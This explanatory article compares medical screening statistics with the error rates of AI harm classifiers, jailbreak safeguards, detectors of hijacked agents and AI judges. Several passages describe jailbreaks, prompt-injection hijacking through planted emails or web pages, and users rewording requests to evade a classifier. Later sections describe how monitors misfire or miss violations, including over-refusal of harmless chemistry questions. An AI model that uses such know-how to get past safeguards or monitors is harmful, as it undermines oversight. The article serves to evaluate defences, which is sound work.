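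Correct flags can do harm too. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and a patient whose doctor finds one may have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. The Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening (2012), in *The benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50 would prevent about 43 deaths from breast cancer and lead to about 129 overdiagnosed cancers. None of the 129 would count as a false positive, because the cancers are real. Similarly, a harm classifier could correctly flag a trivial breach, and someone could lose their account over it.

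### Deciding not to screen

Sometimes the right decision is not to use a test at all. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), a World Health Organization report that still shapes screening policy, sets out ten principles for deciding when to screen. One is that there should be a suitable test. Most of the others concern the conditions in which the test would be used, such as whether an accepted treatment exists, whether diagnostic facilities are available, and whether doctors agree on whom to treat.

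Ovarian cancer shows why those other conditions matter. It is often fatal because doctors find it late, which is the reason to try screening. *Effect of Screening on Ovarian Cancer Mortality* (Buys, Partridge and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial that randomly assigned 78,216 American women to usual care or to yearly screening with a blood test and ultrasound. In the screened group, 3,285 women had false alarms. Surgeons operated on 1,080 of them, and 163 had serious complications. There were 118 deaths from ovarian cancer in the screened group and 100 in the usual-care group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends against screening women who have no symptoms and no known high-risk genetic syndrome.

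A screening test with a low PPV can still be worthwhile, however. In the National Lung Screening Trial, which compared CT scans with chest X-rays in more than 53,000 current and former heavy smokers, 96% of the positive CT results were false. But the scans reduced deaths from lung cancer by 20%. Most people with a false alarm had another scan rather than an operation, which limited the harm.

Galleri has nearly the opposite profile. More than half of its positive results are right, but its benefit is still in doubt. The NHS-Galleri trial randomly assigned about 142,000 people to have the test or not, and its main aim was to reduce the number of cancers found at stage 3 or 4. *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that it did not. Among the 12 cancer types the trial focused on, the tested group had 3% more of these late-stage cancers, a difference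 that could easily be due to chance.

Grail emphasises that stage 4 cancers, which have spread to distant parts of the body, fell by 14%. GRAIL (2026) calls this result "nominally statistically significant", and its margin of error runs from a 26% reduction to almost none. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, calls it not significant. The disagreement is partly about how to interpret a trial that misses its main goal. Statisticians usually treat the other findings of such a trial as leads for further study, since a trial that measures many things will probably find some differences by chance.

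The company argues that the trial missed its goal because the test moved some cancers from stage 4 to stage 3 and found others at stage 3 that nobody had yet found in the comparison group. If so, the comparison group should catch up over time. Doctors found 3,637 cancers in the tested group and 3,400 in the other, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*. But some of the extra cancers might be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have become serious. Longer follow-up, especially of deaths, should help to answer this.

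Experts have drawn different conclusions from these results. An editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine, which Levin-Scherz quotes, asked whether the test was ready for population-wide screening and answered with "an unambiguous 'no.'" In September 2026, an FDA advisory panel voted 7-2 that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 50 and over, according to ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026). The panel split 6-4 on whether the test was effective. These positions are partly compatible, because letting a company market a test requires less justification than inviting a whole population to take it.

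Missed cancers were a bigger worry than false alarms at the FDA meeting. The agency's chief reviewer pointed out that the test had missed two of every three cancers found over the following year. Phil Castle of the National Cancer Institute warned that a negative result could give people a false sense of security, as WVIA's *FDA advisory panel recommends a first* (2026) reports. A classifier with a very strict threshold carries the same risk if people assume unflagged conversations are safe.

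### How doctors read a positive result

Doctors often misjudge what a positive result means, even when they have all the numbers. David Eddy gave the best-known example in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (1982). A woman who had a 1% chance of breast cancer before the test gets a positive mammogram. Mammograms in the example detect 79.2% of cancers and wrongly flag 9.6% of women without cancer. Given the positive result, the chance that she has cancer is between 7% and 8%, but about 95 of the 100 or so physicians Eddy asked put it at about 75%.

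Eddy thought the physicians had mistaken the test's sensitivity for its PPV, as Meehl and Rosen's colleagues had done. He described his sample as informal, so the 95% figure is not a precise estimate, but more careful studies have found the same tendency.

*Interpretation by physicians of clinical laboratory results* (Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys, 1978) describes a question put to 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. They were asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease, if nothing else is known about that person. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 gave it, and the most common answer was 95%. *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of asking 61 people at a Boston-area hospital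 the same question. Fourteen got it right, and the most common answer was still 95%.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage suspected that percentages were part of the difficulty. They restated such problems in natural frequencies, which are simple counts of people from a single group. Eddy's problem then goes like this:

- Out of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer.
- Of those 10, 8 have a positive mammogram.
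- Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also have a positive mammogram.

A reader can now see that 103 women test positive and that 8 of them have cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader doesn't have to remember to multiply by it. Writing "80 out of 100 women with cancer" and "10 out of 100 women without cancer" would not help in the same way, because scaling each group to 100 removes the difference in their sizes.

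In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 German physicians four diagnostic problems, two stated in probabilities and two in natural frequencies. The physicians solved 10% of the problems stated in probabilities and 46% of those stated in natural frequencies. *Meta-analysis of the effect of natural frequencies on Bayesian reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined the results of 35 papers and found a smaller but still large improvement, from about 4% correct to about 24%. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found one reason most people still get the answer wrong: many participants converted the natural frequencies back into probabilities before trying to solve the problem.

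Training can also help. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) describes a session that taught 160 German gynaecologists to use natural frequencies. Beforehand, 21% chose the right answer to a mammography question with four options, slightly worse than guessing. Afterwards, 87% did. They were tested straight after the lesson, so the result is weak evidence of how they would advise a patient a year later.

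A correctly reported PPV can still mislead. Anna Schuh, a professor of molecular diagnostics at Oxford, called Galleri's PPV of about 60% "only fractionally better compared to tossing a coin", according to Newswav's *New blood test can detect more than 50 cancers early*. But tossing a coin for each participant in PATHFINDER 2 would have flagged half of them, and only 1.4% of those flagged would have had cancer. Schuh also said that most positive results from current screening tests are false positives.

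Anyone who reviews flags from a harm classifier could make the mistake Eddy described and read "99% specificity" as a 99% chance that a flag is right. The statement "Of every 106 flagged exchanges, about one is a violation" would be much harder to misread.

### Where the medical comparison breaks down

Medical screening faces the same arithmetic, but some of its remedies depend on conditions that harm classifiers do not meet. Tumours do not change to escape a blood test, so if Galleri catches 39% of cancers this year, it should catch about the same share next year in similar people. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon can reword a request until the classifier stops flagging it, then tell others what worked.

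Doctors also have a more reliable way of finding out who was really ill, although pathologists can be wrong. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared the readings of 115 pathologists with the verdicts of an expert panel. The pathologists agreed with the panel on 96% of invasive cancers but on only 48% of samples with atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer. Human reviewers of conversations also face borderline cases, but without biological facts to guide them. Whether a violent story breaks a policy depends on the policy's wording and the reviewer's interpretation of it.

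Even cancer trials can be slow to establish whether a result is correct. In PATHFINDER 2, doctors gave a whole-body scan to 63 people who had tested positive but whose first investigation had found nothing, and seven of them turned out to have cancer. Without the scan, those seven might have been counted as false alarms. According to an FDA summary, the agency's advisory panel on multi-cancer tests agreed that establishing whether both positive and negative results are correct is critical in designing a trial.

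Missed cancers tend to come to light because patients the test wrongly cleared often develop symptoms. Researchers who follow every patient for a year can count these cases and estimate the test's sensitivity. A missed violation usually leaves no trace once the user has the answer and the conversation ends, so a company that reviews only flagged exchanges will never learn how many it missed.

Checking a harm classifier's flag is cheaper and less invasive than following up a positive medical screen, because a second model or a human reviewer only has to reread the conversation. But classifiers also check people far more often than doctors do. Suppose someone has 20 harmless exchanges a day with the assistant in the running example. If each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, that person has an 18% chance of at least one false flag in a day and a 76% chance in a week. In practice,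 false flags would probably fall mostly on people who write about sensitive subjects, such as nurses and crime novelists.

Patients can refuse a screening test. The FDA panel wanted doctors to tell people, before they decided, that a negative Galleri result does not rule out cancer. Users of an AI assistant may accept monitoring in the terms of service, but they usually cannot opt out of a particular classifier, and they may never learn that it flagged them. A cancer test can also benefit the person who takes it, whereas a classifier that looks for people planning violence mainly protects others. A harmless user whom it flags suffers the consequences of the mistake and is unlikely to benefit from the check.

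## Why error rates measured in testing fail in live traffic

The running example has so far used the same 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity for the test set and live traffic. A real classifier's rates usually differ between the two, because each rate is an average over the items being classified, and a different mix of items gives a different average.

Suppose 98% of the assistant's harmless exchanges are about everyday matters, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them. The other 2% are about subjects close to the policy, such as toxicology or crime fiction, and it wrongly flags 25.5% of those. The overall false-positive rate is then:

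0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 25.5% = 1%

That 2% of exchanges produces about 51,000 of the 99,990 daily false flags. If its share rose to 4%, perhaps because several universities adopted the assistant, the false-positive rate would rise to 1.5%, and reviewers would see 50,000 more false flags a day even though the classifier had not changed. A test set of everyday items would have given a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and one split evenly between the two kinds would have given 13%.

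### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. A test's sensitivity depends on how ill the patients are, because severe disease is often easier to detect than mild disease. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* points out that specificity depends on what else is wrong with the people who don't have the disease, because other conditions can affect the test. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted, two early writers on medical reasoning, thought that both measures depended on the disease and not on the group tested.

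*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity but higher specificity where the disease is rarer. Similarly, a harm classifier tested mainly on blatant violations and tricky harmless text might miss a larger share of violations in live traffic than in testing, but wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless text.

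These changes do not always affect the PPV, which depends on prevalence and the likelihood ratio. If sensitivity and the false-positive rate both fall by half, the PPV stays the same. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) studied 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test and a follow-up examination. Age, the study setting and the result of a human papillomavirus test all affected the smear test's sensitivity or specificity, but not all of them changed its likelihood ratios.

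### Harmless text that resembles a violation

Current classifiers raise few false alarms on ordinary prompts. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 versions of open harm classifiers on maths problems, coding tasks, science questions and everyday instructions. Their average false-positive rates on these prompts ranged from 0.02% to 0.65%, all below the 1% in the running example. With 95% sensitivity and a prevalence of one in 10,000, those rates would give a PPV between 1.4% and 32%. The rates may be slightly too high, since nobody had checked every prompt for harmful content. However, the averages include maths and coding prompts, which almost never caused a false flag. On the everyday instructions alone, the lowest rate for any classifier was 0.09%.

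Hard negatives, which are harmless items that closely resemble violations, cause far more false alarms than ordinary harmless items. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks on AI systems. Granite, a guard model from IBM, wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Two other guards flagged none. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), one guard blocked harmful prompts 87 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless ones, but only 22 points more often than hard negatives. For another guard, the gap shrank only from 80 points to 71.

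A classifier can misjudge an item that wouldn't look suspicious to a person. Anthropic found examples in its own traffic using a system that groups similar conversations, described in *Clio* (2024). The company's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged security-related programming questions and requests for help with CVs and job applications. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

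*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) measures how much hard negatives can change the PPV. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The researchers tested detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of the agent's actions. They set one simple detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data, and it caught 77.1% of the attacks in the test. The table shows what its results would be if 2% of sessions were attacked.

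| Harmless sessions in the test | False-positive rate | PPV at 2% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

The PPV varies threefold even though the detector, the threshold, the attacks and the prevalence are the same in every row. A developer who reported only one of these figures could make the PPV up to three times higher or lower by choosing which harmless sessions to test on.

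Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, an AI judge that reads an agent's actions and decides whether any of them serve a goal the user did not set. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 31.3% of the harmless sessions in one benchmark and 3.8% of those in another. It caught between 87% and 89% of attacks in both. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 5.4% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks at the first benchmark's error rates, and 32% at the second's.

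### Specialist subjects

Experts use the vocabulary of dangerous subjects in their ordinary work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early version of Anthropic's safeguards against requests for help with chemical weapons. One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's answer as it appeared. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model wrote from lists of permitted and forbidden topics.

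The system blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, while the model alone blocked 14%. The researchers measured the cost to harmless users on several kinds of text:

| Text tested | Wrongly flagged, or additional refusals |
|---|---:|
| 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| 1,000 chemistry queries from real chatbot users | 3.4% |
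| Chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

MMLU and GPQA are standard tests of AI models' knowledge, but GPQA's questions are at graduate level. The classifiers wrongly flagged GPQA questions about 17 times as often as MMLU questions. They wrongly flagged random conversations even less often than MMLU questions, presumably because few of the conversations were about chemistry.

The way the researchers chose the thresholds may have contributed to this. They looked for the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within set limits on general chatbot conversations and on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They set no limit on false positives for advanced chemistry.

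Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were not good enough at chemistry. In their comparison, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the harmless questions than smaller ones with the same level of protection against jailbreaks. If that explanation is right, better models should reduce the problem. Anthropic has since developed newer versions of the system.

At these rates, even a rare kind of conversation can produce more false flags than the classifier catches violations. If 10,000 of the assistant's daily exchanges, or one in 1,000, were graduate-level chemistry questions, a false-positive rate of 26.05% would produce about 2,600 false flags a day. That is almost three times the 950 violations the classifier in the running example catches across all its traffic.

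The subjects that cause the most false flags also vary between classifiers. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tests a detector that uses a language model's internal signals. With Llama 3, the detector wrongly flagged none of 750 cybersecurity prompts but 3.9% of 1,000 health questions. With Qwen3, it flagged 12.1% of the cybersecurity prompts and 4.5% of the health questions. Legal questions caused few false flags with either model. A company that changes classifiers therefore cannot assume that subjects that caused few false flags before will still cause few.

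### Unclear policy lines

Some apparent false positives are disagreements about the policy. The Qwen3Guard models sort text into safe, unsafe and controversial, and developers decide whether to flag controversial text. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, flagging it raised one model's false-positive rate on ordinary prompts from 0.02% to 0.16%. The stricter setting also catches at least as many violations, so neither setting is simply better.

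Differences between policies can also make a good classifier look bad. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces a guard called LR-GUARD. A version trained on the WildGuardMix dataset wrongly flagged 6.08% of the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix's test set, but 40.11% of those in another dataset, AEGIS2.0. A version trained on AEGIS2.0 wrongly flagged only 16.46% of the same prompts, though its sensitivity was about four points lower. Much of the 40% is therefore probably due to differences in what the two datasets' creators counted as harmful.

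In *Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 comparison of classifiers on seven benchmarks, Hu deliberately kept each benchmark's own definition of unsafe content. Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. In *TRACE* (2026), which tests 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and answers, the ShieldGemma models instead wrongly flagged harmless text much more often than they missed harmful text. Whether ShieldGemma seems strict or lenient therefore depends on the test.

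The wording of an AI judge's instructions can also change what it flags. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a test of four sets of instructions for detecting commands hidden in text. The share of attacks the judge caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. The judge caught the most attacks when it was told to act as a security analyst, but it also wrongly flagged 40.6% of the prompts from a collection of general instructions and 91.1% of harmless emails. Its average false-positive rate of 18.9% would badly mislead a company that wanted to screen email.

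### Formats and languages missing from training

A classifier can also fail on text that resembles nothing in its training data. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of the tools that agents had used, to imitate a company whose agents use unfamiliar tools. Their simple detector's false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% at the same threshold, and the rate for a more complex detector that read the sequence of tools rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

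The training data contained no unknown tools, so the detectors responded to them essentially arbitrarily, and the scores happened to shift towards an attack. Hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training kept the second detector's false-positive rate between about 5% and 7%, however many names the researchers hid later. Developers who foresee a change in the traffic can sometimes prepare for it in training with little effort.

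Unfamiliar input can also make a classifier miss every violation. *0%, 45%, or 99%* reports that two text-only guards blocked none of 100 harmful requests and none of 200 harmless ones when the requests came through a channel other than text. Their false-positive rate of zero was worthless because their sensitivity was also zero.

A classifier sometimes does well in testing because it relies on patterns that come from how the test data was made. A detector based on word frequencies was nearly perfect on the benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues used for training. But a language model had generated that benchmark from templates, and the term "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones. On a second benchmark, the detector was no better than chance at ranking attacked sessions above harmless ones.

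Differences in language or dialect could cause similar failures, but Hu's benchmark contains only English text and gives no results by dialect. A company with users in many countries would have to measure its false-positive rate separately for each language.

### How many harmless items a test needs

Even a test with the right mix can mislead if it is too small. If a classifier's actual false-positive rate is p, the chance that it flags none of n independent harmless items is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a classifier flags none of n harmless items, its developers can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

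In the running example, half the flags are right when the false positive rate is 0.0095%. To show that a classifier meets this limit, the developers need to test it on about 31,600 harmless items (3/0.000095) without one false flag. The table shows what smaller and larger tests can establish, assuming 95% sensitivity and a prevalence of one in 10,000.

| Harmless items, none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate | Lowest plausible PPV |
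|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 24% |
| 31,600 | 0.0095% | 50% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 90% |

If the classifier wrongly flags one item, the developers need about 50,000 items to show the same 0.0095% limit. Even a classifier with a true error rate ten times lower than that limit has about a one in four chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 31,600 items.

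Testing left wide uncertainty about the word-frequency detector's PPV. The detector flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, so its measured PPV was 100%. But Abbasi and colleagues calculated that its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.4%, which would put its PPV at about 77% if 2% of sessions were attacked. If one session in 10,000 were attacked, its PPV could be below 2%.

A large test does little to establish a classifier's PPV if the classifier flags almost nothing in it. Flater (2019), in *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems*, considers a test that flags one item, correctly. The measured PPV is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 100%. The interval is the same whether the sample contained a hundred items or a million, because only the flagged items provide direct evidence about the PPV. Flater warns that a common formula gives an interval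 of zero width here, which wrongly suggests that the PPV is known exactly.

Small tests also make it difficult to tell whether performance has changed. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) built a system that combines detectors of AI-generated images. It was 94.7% accurate on 2,000 pictures of faces. On 80 screenshots, they could not distinguish its performance from chance or tell whether it had deteriorated more than the best individual detector.

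The rule of three also assumes that the items are a random sample of the harmless traffic the classifier will screen. Thirty thousand rewordings of a few hundred prompts provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate conversations, and a test with no false alarms on maths problems provides little evidence about medical questions. Reviewers also have to confirm that every item is harmless, and they can get this wrong.

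### Restating a benchmark's precision

Benchmarks usually contain far more violations than live traffic. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents and found that between 16% and 86% of the test items were attacks or anomalies. None of the evaluations varied that share. The precision (PPV) reported in each evaluation therefore applies only to traffic with the same share of attacks or anomalies.

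To correct for this, a reader can put the benchmark's sensitivity and false-positive rate into the PPV formula with the prevalence of live traffic. If the benchmark's authors report only precision and the share of violations, the odds form does the same job:

live odds = benchmark odds × (live prior odds / benchmark prior odds)

A classifier with 90% precision on a balanced test, where half the items are violations, has odds of 9 to 1 that a flag is right. The prior odds were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If only one in 10,000 items is a violation, the same likelihood ratio gives odds of 9 to 9,999, which is a precision of about 0.09%.

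The next table applies this correction to the version of LR-GUARD trained on WildGuardMix. The share of harmful prompts in each test set can be calculated from the published results.

| Test set | Harmful prompts | Likelihood ratio | Published PPV | PPV at 1% | PPV at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 14.2 | 91.7% | 12.6% | 0.14% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 54% | 2.3 | 73.3% | 2.3% | 0.02% |
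| ToxicChat | 7% | 17.0 | 56.6% | 14.6% | 0.17% |

Of the three benchmarks, the guard has its highest likelihood ratio on ToxicChat, which consists of prompts that real users sent to a chatbot. Its published PPV is lowest there because only 7% of the prompts are harmful. Ranking the benchmarks by PPV without correcting for the share of harmful prompts would put them in the wrong order.

A change in prevalence can also change which classifier seems best. Hu compared the models' weighted mistakes at different shares of harmful content, and OLMo-2-7B ranked best when harmful content was rare and misses and false alarms counted equally. Yet it missed 54% of the harmful items, and at a prevalence of 1% it would make about ten times as many mistakes as a classifier that never flagged anything.

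Restating the PPV this way corrects only for prevalence. The false-positive rate needs its own correction because the benchmark's mix of harmless items may differ from that in live traffic. The developers can measure the rate for each kind of harmless item, then average those rates, weighting each by that kind's share of harmless live traffic. If hard negatives made up 1% of harmless sessions instead of 27%, the simple hijacking detector's false-positive rate would fall from 19.2% to 12.1%, and its PPV at 2% prevalence would rise from 7.6% to 11.5%. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of traffic missing from the benchmark.

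### Different error rates for different users

An average for the whole service can also hide large differences between its users. Anthropic's early classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry queries, about nine times the 0.38% increase in refusals across all conversations. If violations were equally common in both and caught equally often, a flag on a chemistry query would be much less likely to be right than a flag on conversations overall.

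But violations are probably not equally common across subjects. A request for help with a chemical weapon is a chemistry query, so violations of this policy must be more common in chemistry than elsewhere. If chemistry made up 1% of traffic and contained every violation, the violation rate in chemistry would be 100 times the average. Flags on chemistry queries could then be more reliable than average despite chemistry's higher false-positive rate, and every flag on any other subject would be false.

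A harmless chemist who had 20 chemistry conversations, each with an independent 3.4% chance of a false flag, would have a 50% chance of at least one false flag. If the chance per conversation were 0.38%, the chance of at least one would be 7%.

Some groups face more false flags without being any more likely to break the rules. In one of Hu's examples, the writer says coming out to their parents was very hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged this as unsafe. If a classifier often makes that mistake, gay users will have a higher false-positive rate without a higher violation rate to offset it, so flags on their messages will be less reliable than flags on other people's. Hu reports no error rates by group, so the example doesn't show how common the mistake is.

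## What a flag-rate dashboard can and cannot show

A company can count its classifier's flags every day without labelling anything, so the flag rate is an obvious number to put on a dashboard. When it goes up, people are likely to conclude that violations have gone up too. But the flag rate adds true and false flags together:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

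In the running example, the flag rate is 1.0094%. True flags contribute only 0.0095% and false flags the other 0.9999%.

| Change | Flag rate | Flags a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.0094% | 100,940 |
| Violations stop altogether | 1.0000% | 100,000 |
| Violations double | 1.0188% | 101,880 |
| Violations rise tenfold | 1.0940% | 109,400 |
| Sensitivity falls to 50% | 1.0049% | 100,490 |
| False-positive rate rises to 1.1% | 1.1094% | 110,939 |

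A rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1% increases the flag rate about ten times as much as a doubling of violations would. It increases the flag rate slightly more than even a tenfold rise in violations, which would be an emergency for most companies.

Small changes in harmless traffic can cause this. In the earlier example, 2% of harmless exchanges were about subjects close to the policy. If that share rose to 2.04%, the classifier would raise about as many extra flags as if violations had doubled.

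Counting more exchanges would not help much, because the daily total also shifts when usage changes, such as when students go on holiday, a film about a poisoning comes out, or the company signs up a hospital. If usage stayed the same, chance alone would usually move the total by no more than about 620 flags either way, so the 940 extra flags from a doubling of violations would stand out.

When violations are this rare, the flag rate nearly equals the false-positive rate, so it can be useful for tracking false positives. A sudden jump suggests a bug, a faulty classifier update or a new kind of traffic. To find out which, engineers can run the classifier every day on the same fixed set of texts. If the flag rate on those texts stays the same, the jump probably came from a change in the traffic rather than in the classifier.

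The flag rate is a much better measure of violations if the classifier's false-positive rate is low enough. At a false-positive rate of 0.0095%, half the flags would be correct, and doubling the number of violations would raise the flag rate by 50%.

### The ceiling on the PPV

A classifier cannot raise more true flags than there are violations, so the flag rate puts a limit on the PPV:

PPV ≤ prevalence / flag rate

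The PPV reaches its ceiling, the violation rate divided by the flag rate, only if the classifier catches every violation. In the running example, the ceiling is 0.01% divided by 1.0094%, or 0.99%, and the actual PPV is 0.94%.

Applying this limit requires only the flag rate and a rough estimate of how common violations are, not a test of the classifier. If a safeguard fires in 5% of sessions and at most one session in 1,000 breaks the policy, at least 98% of its flags are false. The limit also works in reverse. If a vendor claims that 90% of flags are right at a flag rate of 1%, at least 0.9% of the traffic must break the policy for the claim to be true.

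### Testing whether an assistant keeps a rule

Developers face the same problem when they compare two versions of an assistant by counting an AI judge's flags. If the new version gets half as many flags, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, it may misbehave half as often, or it may do fewer harmless things that look like misbehaviour.

Suppose the old version never breaks a certain rule and the new one breaks it once in 10,000 responses. A judge with the running example's error rates would flag 1.0000% of the old version's responses and 1.0094% of the new one's. The usual formula for the number of responses needed from each version is:

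n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two flag rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test needs about 18 million responses per version.

| True violation rate, compared with zero | Responses per version, judge with a 1% false-positive rate | Responses per version, judge with a 0.1% false-positive rate |
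|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 2,600 | 990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 184,000 | 26,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 million | 1.8 million |

Even 18 million responses would be enough only if the judge had exactly the same false-positive rate on both versions. If the new version gave longer medical answers and the judge wrongly flagged 1.01% of its harmless responses instead of 1.00%, the difference would look like a violation rate of one in 10,000. Collecting more responses would not correct this error, and it would make the developers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

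Reading the flags takes far less work. Among 17,000 responses from the new version, the judge would flag about 170, and there is an 80% chance that at least one of those is a real violation. One confirmed violation shows that the rate is not zero, but it gives little information about how high the rate is.

### Correcting the flag rate for known errors

If the classifier's error rates are known, the flag-rate formula can be solved for prevalence. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

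prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the running example, that is 0.0094% divided by 94%, which gives the correct prevalence of 0.01%.

The correction fails if the estimated false-positive rate is even slightly wrong. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.01% and the true false-positive rate is 1%, but the company's tests put that rate at 0.9%. The formula then gives a prevalence of 0.116%, almost 12 times too high. If the tests put the rate at 1.1%, the formula gives −0.096%, which is impossible. Both results come from an error of 0.1 percentage points, which is ten times the true prevalence. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. If the company thought the classifier caught 90% of violations when it actually caught 95%, its prevalence estimate would be only about 6% too high.

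Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports an audit of language models that recommend products and films, in which an AI judge decided whether each recommended title was in the catalogue. The researchers had only three human-labelled examples of titles missing from the film catalogue. Three of their four corrected rates were negative, so they kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

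Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses a language model to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its rules. It normally publishes the uncorrected estimate, and corrects for the model's errors once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). In the running example, the false-positive rate is 99% of the measured prevalence, far above that threshold.

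The correction is also least reliable when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues show that uncertainty about the false-positive rate then dominates, so a company needs human labels for very many harmless items. In the running example, reviewers would have to label about 4.3 million harmless exchanges to get the margin of error down to 0.01 percentage points, which is still as large as the prevalence itself.

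### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this correction to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and estimated its error rates from 200 human labels. Ordinary confidence intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time.

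*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a human-labelled sample. The researchers repeatedly resampled both the papers and these error rates to calculate their confidence intervals. But the sample contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments, so they had to assume the judge was equally accurate on those, which they call plausible but untested.

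Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, corrects the judge's rate directly instead of estimating the two error rates separately. The judge labels a large set of responses, and people label a small random sample of the same kind of responses. Researchers subtract the human rate from the judge's rate on the small sample, then subtract that difference from the judge's rate on the large set. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate instead and gives the judge's labels more weight when they are more informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference gives less variable estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

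When violations are as rare as in the running example, none of these corrections beats human labels alone by a useful amount. The table shows roughly how many human labels each method needs in that example for a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. These estimates use the published variance formulas and assume that the judge can label unlimited traffic.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---:|
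| Rogan–Gladen correction | 4.3 million |
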